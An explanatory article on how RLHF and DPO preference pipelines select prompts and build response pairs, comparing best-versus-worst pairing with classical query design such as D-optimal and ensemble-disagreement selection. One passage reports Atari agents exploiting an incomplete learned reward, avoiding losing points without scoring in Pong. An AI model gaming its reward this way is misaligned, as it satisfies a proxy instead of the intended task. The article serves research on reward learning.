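# How preference pipelines adapt through prompt curation and response-pair construction

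## What a preference pipeline chooses and what adaptivity means

Large language models first learn to predict text. That alone does not make a good assistant, so developers then train them on preference data. Each item consists of a prompt, two responses, and a preference label, a judgment that one response is better. This kind of training is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the feedback now often comes from another model. Comparisons became common because human raters struggle to score a response accurately on an absolute scale and find it easier to pick the better of two, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues explain in *RLHF Workflow* (2024).

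OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for preference pipelines. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and later ranked the language model's answers from best to worst. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions to train the language model.

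Anyone who runs such a pipeline has to decide which comparisons to make, because a model can produce any number of responses to a prompt, but labeling them takes money or computing time. Long before language models, statisticians proposed choosing each comparison for what they expected to learn from its outcome. Most current pipelines instead curate the prompts, sample many responses, score them with a model, and pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Whether that counts as adapting, and to what, depends on the details of these steps.

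### One prompt from start to finish

Given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue," the language model in training generates four answers, A, B, C and D, which form the candidate pool. The model is called the policy because it defines a distribution over responses to a prompt. The pipeline takes two of the answers, say A and C, and a labeller marks A as better. A is now the "chosen" response and C the "rejected" one, but these labels are only relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every available response may be wrong, and a model can still learn from a sound judgment about which is less wrong.

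The label now has to change the policy, and there are two common routes. The older one goes through a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Labellers supply orderings and no scores, so the training needs an assumption that connects the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

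Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. If A scores 2.0 and C scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2.5 gives 92%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change A's chance of winning, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A to C is 73%, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picks A. Picking C raises the loss to 1.31 and makes the correction to the scores correspondingly larger. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the policy's average score, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the policy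 before this stage.

The newer route skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy under that penalty has a known formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the score of a response through the policy itself, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, averaged over all pairs:

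$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The policy being trained is $\pi_\theta$, the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\rho(y)$ is the probability of a response $y$ under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the implied chance that A beats C is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose after some training the log probability of A has risen by 6 and that of C has fallen by 4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the implied chance is again 73%, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. Each step pushes the probability of A up and that of C down, with a weight that shrinks as the implied chance that A beats C rises, from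 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at this later point.

The DPO loss uses the label only to tell which response in a pair is preferred, not by how much. At the start of training, a pair that a reward model scores 2.5 points apart has the same loss as a pair it scores 0.1 apart. A builder who believes that pairs with wide gaps make better training data therefore has to select for them when choosing the pairs, because plain DPO doesn't take the size of the gap as an input.

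### Where the choices are

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes the pipeline as three draws: a prompt from a task distribution, a set of candidate responses from a generation method, and a preference signal from an evaluator. A builder can change the data through five decisions.

The designers of a preference pipeline first choose the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and took at most 200 from any one user. The designers then decide which models produce the responses, how many responses to sample, and with how much randomness. Dong and colleagues built their pairs from eight responses by the current policy, half of them sampled at a higher temperature than the rest. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected one response from each of 30 open-weight models.

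The pipeline must then choose which pairs of responses to compare. Four candidates allow 6 pairs and thirty allow 435. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this choice by having each contractor rank four to nine responses and training on every pair the ranking implied, up to 36 per prompt. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so when the team shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfit in a single pass. The team had to process all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

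The labeller may be a person, a reward model, or an AI judge, which is a language model that gives labels or scores in place of a human. Finally, the pipeline may discard some labelled pairs.

### Before the label and after it

Some of these decisions are made before anyone knows which response is better, while others depend on knowing it. This affects how many responses must be judged per prompt, which Melikidze and colleagues counted for the rules they compared. A random pair requires judging two responses. The recipe behind UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, requires four, because a judge scores four random candidates and the winner is paired with one of the other three. Pairing the best candidate in the whole pool with the worst requires judging every candidate, 30 in their setup. Rules that pick a pair by estimated uncertainty require only two judgments, because they pick the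 pair before any response is judged. One rule requires none, because it pairs a large model's response with one from a small model in the same family and presumes that the large model's response is better.

*OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out research tasks, uses a typical form of selection after the fact. An AI judge scores several attempts at each task before any pairs are formed. The pipeline then pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and a filter keeps only those of the four pairs in which the chosen attempt scored strictly higher than the rejected one.

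The same pair can be selected before or after labelling. If a reward model ranks the pool and a person then compares the top and bottom responses, selection comes first. If the reward model's ranking is itself the label, as in Dong and colleagues' pipeline, the whole pool is labelled before the pair is selected. This takes little compute with a reward model, which can rank eight responses in eight scoring passes. With people it would mean paying someone to read all eight, in a market where Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. Selecting after labelling makes sense where labels are cheap, and the practice has spread along with AI judges and ready-made reward models.

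### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the responses come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from anything else, such as an older checkpoint or another company's model. In practice, people use the term more loosely. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" for responses from the current family of models, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses from a recent checkpoint as on-policy.

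Adaptivity matters because a policy that trains for long on a fixed dataset drifts until it writes text unlike anything in the dataset. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early RLHF work in which the ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the starting model's averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Labels on the starting model's responses provide little information about the quality of such different text.

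Pipelines differ in how often they update the policy that generates responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with a simulated human labeller, compares three versions. The offline version draws every response from the starting model, the periodic version retrains and switches to the new policy after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, and the online version updates the policy after every batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the corresponding loop for DPO, which samples several responses from the current policy, scores them, takes the highest as chosen and the lowest as rejected, applies the loss, and samples again.

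Dong and colleagues measured the benefit of a slower version of that loop, with three rounds of fresh data. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 22.5% for a version trained with ordinary offline DPO. The two runs differed both in how the pairs were formed and in whose responses they contained, so the gain can only be attributed to the recipe as a whole.

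### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Papers disagree on which of these pipelines are adaptive. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term for any pipeline that collects further preference data during training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls standard online sampling passive, because it relies on the policy's own randomness to produce anything new. Melikidze and colleagues fault random and best-of-N selection for a "lack of adaptivity". *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) calls an algorithm adaptive when it picks informative pairs to query.

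Asking what a choice depends on resolves most of the disagreement. A choice is *fixed* if nothing learned during the run can change it. It is *model-driven* if it changes with the current policy or the current reward model's scores. It is *uncertainty-driven* if it depends on an explicit estimate of the system's remaining uncertainty about people's preferences. The examples below show that these categories are independent of whether the choice comes before or after the label.

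| Rule for getting a pair | Selection relative to the label | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair from the starting model (Asghari and colleagues, offline) | Before | Fixed |
| Best and worst of 30 outside models' responses, by an unchanging judge (Melikidze and colleagues) | After | Fixed |
| Random pair from the current policy (Asghari and colleagues, online) | Before | Model-driven |
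| Best and worst of eight from the current policy (Dong and colleagues) | After | Model-driven |
| Pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most (Asghari and colleagues) | Before | Uncertainty-driven |
| Discarding samples about which a reward model is unsure (methods that Song surveys) | After | Uncertainty-driven |

Best-versus-worst pairing appears in two categories. If the responses came from outside models and the judge never changed, this rule would produce the same pairs at the end of training as at the start. Sampling responses from the current policy makes the pairs change as the policy trains.

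Best-versus-worst pairing still does not respond to uncertainty. Suppose the reward model scores responses A, B, C and D to the question about the sky at 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and −0.5. Best-versus-worst pairing selects A and D. Now suppose the pipeline has an ensemble of reward models. Half of them predict a 90% chance that A beats D, and half predict 95%. For B against C, half predict an 85% chance that B wins, and half predict 35%. The variance of the predictions is a hundred times larger for B and C, so a rule based on ensemble disagreement selects that pair instead. Asghari and colleagues use such a rule, with a hundred small networks on top of a shared one and sixteen candidates per prompt. They note that a pair with an almost certain winner is expected to provide little information.

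A close call is different from an uncertain one. If every member of the ensemble gave B exactly 50%, the variance would be zero, indicating confidence that people are split. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* that this kind of noise in human judgments persists however many labels one collects. An uncertainty-driven rule is useful to the extent that it distinguishes close calls from uncertain ones.

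Dong and colleagues argue that best-versus-worst pairing can stand in for uncertainty. Their theory calls for one policy that makes the best use of past labels and another that explores where uncertainty relative to the first is greatest. They have a formula for that uncertainty only in the simplest case, where the score is a linear function of known features. In other cases, they look for two policies that differ as much as possible, so they take the best of eight responses and the worst of eight. They also drop pairs of identical responses because they think little uncertainty can remain there.

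In the linear case, the uncertainty about a pair depends on how the two responses differ and on how many earlier comparisons have tested the same difference. Each label on a short answer against a rambling one therefore reduces how much the next such label adds. The substituted ranking by score does not account for earlier comparisons. Even after ten thousand labels in favour of short answers, it will keep pairing short answers with rambling ones wherever the reward model scores them furthest apart. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes a related point about quality: a higher score for the chosen response does not by itself make the comparison more informative.

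The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses can still be a good pair for training the policy, even if they are a poor pair to show a labeller. Asghari and colleagues treat the two uses separately. In their online version, the labeller compares two responses chosen at random from the sixteen. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses are used only to update the policy, where the reward model supplies the signal and no label is needed.

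## How classical query design picks the next comparison

Query selection means choosing each comparison for the information its answer is expected to provide, and it has two classical forms. Decision analysts calculate how much an answer would improve the decision that depends on it, while statisticians calculate how much more precise it would make their estimate of what people want. Both score every possible question this way and ask the highest-scoring one next.

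### The value of an answer to a decision

Suppose a doctor has to recommend one of two treatments. The patient values the outcome of treatment A at 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 is the best. The doctor doesn't know how much the patient values the outcome of treatment B, and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. B's expected value is 0.5, so a doctor who asks nothing should recommend A.

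Suppose the doctor can ask whether she values B's outcome above 0.6. She has a 40% chance of saying yes. If she does, the expected value of B rises to 0.8, and the doctor recommends B. If she says no, A remains the better choice, at 0.6. The expected result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, compared with 0.6 without the question. The difference, 0.08, is the question's expected value of information.

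A question with the cutoff at 0.5 would halve the doctor's uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no answer can do, but it is worth only 0.075 because after a yes, B's value might still lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where A is better. A question with the cutoff at 0.1 is worth nothing, since the doctor would recommend A after either answer. Once the patient has answered the question at 0.6, no further question is worth anything, even though a yes leaves B's value anywhere between 0.6 and 1. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a paper on planning such interviews, notes more generally that a good decision seldom requires full knowledge of someone's preferences, and that one can skip any question whose burden outweighs its value.

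*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses this calculation in a procedure for advising pregnant women on prenatal testing. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman weighs these outcomes. The procedure starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome. This distribution was estimated from the answers of 51 women in an earlier study. In each question, the woman chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. After each answer, the program removes the utility values that the answer rules out, recalculates the best recommendation and computes the value of each possible next question. It stops when the expected loss from giving the current recommendation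 falls below a threshold.

In principle, the cutoff in such a question could take infinitely many values. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the values of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable cutoff is one where two strategies have the same expected utility, such as 0.6 in the example above, so only a short list of cutoffs needs checking. Their model had 108 outcomes, but the procedure needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, to reach the looser of two thresholds, and 5.9 to 9.0 to reach the stricter one. The average loss was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team tested the procedure on women it had left out when estimating the distribution, but all 51 women took part in the same study, so the results are weak evidence about women whose values differ from that group's.

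The procedure looks only one question ahead because there are too many possible sequences of questions and answers to evaluate them all. It can therefore undervalue a question whose answer changes the decision only in combination with another answer. However, the questions it chose were fairly easy. People answer least reliably when two options are almost equally attractive, and the cutoffs were on average 0.21 away from the woman's own point of indifference.

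### How much a comparison adds to an estimate

In preference training, the decision is the whole trained policy, so calculating the value of one comparison exactly would mean training the policy once for each possible answer and comparing the results. Statisticians instead try to learn the parameters behind people's preferences as precisely as possible, which takes less computation.

Assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as its length or its number of factual errors, and that the weights $\beta$ are unknown. Let $d$ be the vector of differences between the features of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(\beta^\top d)$. The information matrix of a set of comparisons is then

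$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

The outer product $dd^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the $j$th difference times the $kth$. The formula comes from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the model's probability for the observed labels. One label contributes $(h-p)d$ to its slope, where $h$ is 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. Differentiating again gives $-p(1-p)dd^\top$. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves, the more precisely the labels determine $\beta$, and with many labels the inverse of $M$ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. Since the second derivative doesn't contain $h$, anyone with a guess at $\beta$ can calculate what a label will add before a labeller gives it.

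Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that a good comparison needs responses with very different features and a highly uncertain outcome. Their analogy is a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player because the result is almost certain.

Ranking comparisons requires reducing the matrix $M$ to a single number. D-optimal design uses the determinant, which grows as the region of plausible weights shrinks. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,d^\top M^{-1} d$, where $d^\top M^{-1} d$ is approximately the current variance of the estimated score gap. A comparison therefore increases the determinant most when its outcome is uncertain and earlier labels provide little information about the difference it tests.

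For example, with two features, brevity and accuracy, $M$ might start as the identity matrix, which represents vague prior knowledge. A hundred labels on pairs that differ by one unit in brevity, where the shorter response has a 73% chance of winning, raise the entry for brevity from 1 to about 21. One more such label increases the determinant by about 1%. A label on a pair that differs by one unit in accuracy, where the more accurate response has a 73% chance of winning, increases it by 20%. Even if that chance were 92%, the increase would be about 7%. Choosing pairs by this increase therefore accounts for past comparisons, which best-versus-worst pairing does not do.

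### When a near-tie is the best question

Selecting the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50% is a popular shortcut that maximizes the factor $p(1-p)$. It can choose an uninformative pair, since an outcome can be uncertain simply because the two responses are almost the same.

For example, suppose responses differ in a single feature and a response's score is $\theta$ times that feature, where $\theta$ is unknown and sets the scale of the scores. Two responses that differ by $d$ in the feature have a score gap of $z = \theta d$, and a label on them adds $d^2p(1-p)$ to the information about $\theta$. Measuring the error in $\theta$ relative to $\theta$ multiplies this by $\theta^2$, which gives $z^2p(1-p)$.

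| Score gap $z$ | Chance $p$ that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information about the scale, $z^2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

With a gap of 0, the label is a coin flip whatever the value of $\theta$. With a gap of 6, the better response almost always wins, even if $\theta$ is somewhat larger or smaller. One label at a gap of 2.4 provides about as much information as seven at 0.5 or five at 6. The most informative gap is 2.399, where $p$ is 0.917. It solves $z(2p-1) = 2$, which comes from setting the derivative of $z^2p(1-p)$ to zero.

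Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues, in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, derived the same numbers in the 1990s for transport surveys, in which people choose between, say, a slow cheap journey and a fast expensive one. Survey designers at the time favoured marginal choices because they thought these gave the most information. In a test on motorists' parking choices, Toner and colleagues' design outperformed a standard one, even though its estimates were further from the values they had assumed in advance. They had to assume values because the ideal feature difference depends on $\theta$. When there are several parameters, no single design is ideal for all of them.

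Near-ties are the best choice when the size of the feature difference is fixed, because then only $p(1-p)$ can vary. The size is fixed when responses have no features in common and each needs its own learned score. For example, three responses A, B and C might have evenly spaced scores. Each pair's difference vector has one entry of 1, one of −1 and one of 0, so all three differences are the same size. If the scores are equal, the D-optimal plan compares all three pairs equally often. As the spacing grows, the plan spends a smaller share of comparisons on A and C, the pair that best-versus-worst pairing would choose. That share reaches zero at a spacing of about 1.06, where each response beats the next one down 74% of the time, and stays at zero for wider spacings.

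*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) extends this kind of analysis to larger sets. It proves that any D-optimal design that uses as few distinct pairs as possible links the items in a single chain. For four responses with wide gaps between them, the chain consists of the three pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Comparing all six pairs equally often would then take about twice as many labels for the same precision.

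The best plan thus depends on the scores one is trying to learn. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) traces this finding to statistical work from 2008 showing that the optimal comparisons can change substantially with those scores. In practice, one can start from a rough guess of the scores and choose new comparisons as labels come in, or settle for a design that does tolerably well whatever the scores are.

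Near-ties can also be informative when features offset each other. A long, accurate response and a short, less accurate one may have nearly equal scores but differ greatly on both features, so $d$ is large and $p$ is still close to 0.5. Schwabe, Graßhoff and colleagues found in *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models* that optimal designs come close to this kind of balance when one quantitative feature can vary without limit. Price could be that feature, since a survey designer can raise it until it cancels almost any other advantage.

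Shen and colleagues compared these ideas on language reward models. They treated the inputs to a reward model's final layer as the features and that layer's weights as $\beta$, and used the current model to estimate each $p$. Their experiments used two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and responses from three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model labelled the comparisons in place of a human. D-optimal selection produced better and more stable reward models than choosing the closest predicted ties or the widest predicted gaps. The team judged each reward model by how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and by the quality of its top-ranked response. In a small two-dimensional demonstration, the widest-gap rule kept comparing a few extreme points with many others, which explored new areas but made the comparisons lopsided.

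### Choosing video clips by ensemble disagreement

A deep network that learns its own features has no ready-made vector $d$, and it has too many parameters for the full matrix. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead chose queries by the disagreement among three networks. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Each network learned to predict those comparisons from its own random resample of the labelled pairs. To choose the next queries, the team drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they would show, had each network predict the probability that the first clip would win, and sent the labeller the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance.

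Ensemble disagreement is related to the determinant rule. If $v$ is the variance of the estimated score gap and the uncertainty is small, a comparison increases the determinant by a fraction $p(1-p)v$, while the variance of the predicted probabilities is about $[p(1-p)]^2v$. Disagreement therefore penalises lopsided pairs more heavily. In the one-feature example, it peaks at a gap of about 1.5, where the better response wins 82% of the time and a label provides nearly 80% of the maximum information. Choosing pairs by disagreement is thus a decent approximation to the determinant rule if the ensemble's spread reflects what the labels have left undetermined, though three networks give only a rough estimate of that spread.

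To test the rule, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random selection and kept everything else the same. Both versions drew their clips from the agent's behaviour during training, so both were model-driven, but only the original was also uncertainty-driven. The labels were simulated from each task's true reward, so they contained no human mistakes. There were 700 labels per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. In learning curves averaged over five runs for robotics and three for Atari, selecting by disagreement helped in many tasks but performed worse than random selection in some. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, read the curves as showing better sample efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks.

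Christiano and colleagues call the rule a "crude approximation" and name the expected value of information as the ideal. The two can select different comparisons, because disagreement measures uncertainty about the reward even where resolving it would not change the agent's behavior. For example, three networks may disagree strongly about which of two ways of falling over is worse, but the answer is useless to an agent that has already learned to stay upright.

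In another test, the team collected all the labels at the start of training. The networks learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which resulted in extremely long volleys. Random queries spread throughout training avoided this problem because they covered new behaviour as it appeared.

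Disagreement remained a common choice in robotics and control. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment because it had reliably led to the best policies in an earlier comparison of sampling methods. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), the labeller sees a pair only if its disagreement score exceeds a threshold. The score is 0 when all the reward models agree and 1 when they split evenly.

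### What these methods need, and what language models changed

All of these methods need a manageable description of what is still unknown. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (Ryzhov, 2026) addresses problems that have one, such as adjusting a hearing aid or an exoskeleton by asking the user which of two settings works better. After every answer, a short formula updates the estimate and its uncertainty. The method then proposes a pair with a large expected increase in the logarithm of a determinant. It sometimes replaces that pair with two closer settings that lie between the original ones, because distant pairs reduce uncertainty more but also let approximation errors build up.

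For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the full information matrix would have 64 quintillion entries. Using only the final layer avoids this, but the choice of pairs then depends on how good that layer's features are. Shen and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

An ensemble can estimate uncertainty without the matrix, but this worked poorly when Gleave and Irving tried it with a pretrained language model. They built ensembles from a model with 417 million parameters and trained them on people's comparisons of summaries. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one that a selection rule ranked highest. Neither selecting by ensemble variance nor selecting the closest predicted ties did better than random selection. They then used a simulated labeller whose true probabilities they knew, and found that the ensemble's estimated uncertainty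 had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its actual error. They suspect that the members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. If so, pretraining reduces the number of labels a reward model needs but makes it harder to choose the most useful ones. Later work has tried to restore diversity, for instance with epistemic neural networks, which represent uncertainty within a single model.

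The near-tie rule probably failed for another reason, as Gleave and Irving suspect it favoured pairs of genuinely similar quality, where each label is mostly noise. They also caution that results from choosing among existing pairs of summaries may understate what a system could gain by generating new pairs.

Selecting queries is also worthwhile only if labels are expensive compared with the work of choosing them. In 2017 the margin was thin. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari experiment at about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage, with contractors taking three to five seconds per comparison. Judging text takes much longer. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. The move to language therefore strengthened the case for choosing queries carefully.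 AI judges and ready-made reward models have since made most labels cheap, but the case still holds where people provide the labels.

Classical methods also assume an update after each answer. Chajewska and colleagues recalculated everything at that point, whereas a language-model pipeline usually sends out labelling jobs in large batches. If a pipeline scores pairs individually and takes the top thousand, many of them may test the same difference. The determinant can score a whole batch together, which discourages such repetition. Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They tried batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and got better results from the smaller ones. They could update often because they kept the language model frozen and retrained only a small network on top of it, which took a few minutes even with 10,000 labels.

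Finally, a survey designer can construct the ideal comparison by setting the price and duration of a journey at will, but a preference pipeline has to pick from whatever responses its models write. If all four answers about the blue sky are equally accurate and differ only in length, no selection rule can find a pair that tests how much people care about accuracy.

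## Choosing the prompts

The prompt largely determines how the responses in a candidate pool can differ. Most models answer "Are you an AI assistant?" in nearly the same way every time, whereas a hard math problem produces both correct and wrong answers. By choosing prompts, builders can therefore influence what a model will learn from the comparisons before collecting any labels. They usually begin with simple cleaning rules, and some then score each prompt by the responses it produces.

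### Cleaning and balancing the pool

Users of the original GPT-3 models seldom wrote instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write the first set of prompts. These were arbitrary tasks, instructions with worked examples, and prompts based on use cases that customers had described when applying for access. Once an early version of InstructGPT existed, most prompts came from customers trying it in OpenAI's web interface, where OpenAI notified them that their data might be used for training.

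The team's rule against prompts with a long shared opening catches templates, where a customer pastes new text under the same instruction each time, but it misses repeated requests that are worded differently. The cap on each user's prompts keeps any one user from dominating the data. The team also split the data by user, so no one's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets, and removed personal information from the training prompts. Labellers skipped prompts whose task was very unclear.

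These rules limit individual users but don't change the mix of tasks customers ask for. In the reward model data, 46% of customers' prompts asked for new text, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and only 2% asked the model to extract information from a text. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

Prompts built from a template can make up a large part of a public collection too. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 250,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. About 70,000 opened with the same request to write image descriptions for the program Midjourney, and the team removed them all.

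To check coverage, builders can have a language model sort the prompts by topic. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for public preference datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*. Requests for information made up about half of UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6% of the general datasets.

### Preference variance

Cleaning still leaves many prompts whose responses are all about equally good, and a comparison between two such responses has little to teach. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a score that identifies these prompts before anyone labels them. They sample $n$ responses from the initial policy, score them with a fixed reward model $r$, and calculate the preference variance:

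$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left( \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right)^2$$

The term with $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that response $y_i$ beats response $y_j$. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so the probabilities average 1/2, and the variance is their mean squared distance from 1/2.

Three responses that all score 0 have a preference variance of 0, because each has a 50% chance of beating any other. If the scores are 0, 0 and 3, the tied pair still contributes nothing, but the third response has a 95% chance of beating each of the others. Those two pairs contribute 0.205 each, and the average over the three pairs is about 0.14. Preference variance cannot exceed 0.25.

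With only two responses per prompt, preference variance ranks prompts in the same order as the reward margin. With more responses, it also reflects how many pairs have widely different scores. Suppose one prompt has responses scored 0, 0, 0, 0 and 6, and another has responses scored 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. The widest margin is 6 for both, but the preference variance is 0.10 for the first and 0.17 for the second. If the reward model wrongly scored the first prompt's outlier 60, the widest margin would grow tenfold, but the preference variance would hardly change.

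Guo and colleagues justify the measure with a bound on the DPO gradient, the direction and size of the update that a prompt produces:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 8 \beta L \gamma \cdot \text{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum response length and $\gamma$ limits how strongly the network's outputs react to a change in its parameters. The proof splits the pairs by whether their predicted chance lies within a threshold $c$ of 1/2. Pairs within the threshold contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of the pairs lie further out, which limits their contribution. The sum of the two limits is smallest when $c$ is the cube root of $2\,\text{PVar}$. This gives the cube root in the bound, so an eightfold drop in preference variance only halves the bound. Because this is an upper bound, high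 preference variance allows a large update but does not guarantee one.

The bound also limits DPO's first update to zero for every prompt, although DPO does learn from its first step. The subscript $\theta$ means that the chances come from the policy's own implied scores, not from the external reward model, and those chances are all 50% when DPO starts. The proof averages over pairs in random order and leaves out the labels, so the updates cancel.

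Including the labels gives a better argument for the practical score. If a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $q$, the average first update from that pair is $\beta(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log probabilities. When the labeller finds all the responses equally good, each label still moves the policy, but the moves cancel on average. The important quantity at the start is therefore how far the labeller's probabilities are from 1/2, which the external reward model estimates.

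### What the experiments on preference variance found

Guo and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on prompts from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. They then trained each model on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's length-adjusted win rates with Chatbot Arena prompts were 36.2% for the high-variance half, 33.6% for the random half and 32.9% for the low-variance half. With UltraFeedback prompts, the rates were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%.

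The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so many of the individual differences could be noise. The direction of the differences is more convincing. Across the two models, two datasets and three evaluation measures, the top half beat the random half in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other. However, the comparisons are not independent, because each trained model is used in three of them.

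In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues compared selecting prompts by preference variance with selecting them by the widest reward margin between any two responses. They used two other datasets and Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Preference variance did better in all six settings, by 0.4 to 2.1 points of length-adjusted win rate. They conclude that its advantage grows when the reward model is less reliable, but the advantage was largest with the 3-billion-parameter model, not the smallest. In one setting, the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance scored 35.1%, the half with the lowest scored 35.0% and the half with the widest margins scored 34.7%, which is effectively no difference.

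A model trained on existing labels for the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance reached a length-adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for a model trained on the full dataset and 24.8% for the model before training. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but Djuhera and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4.

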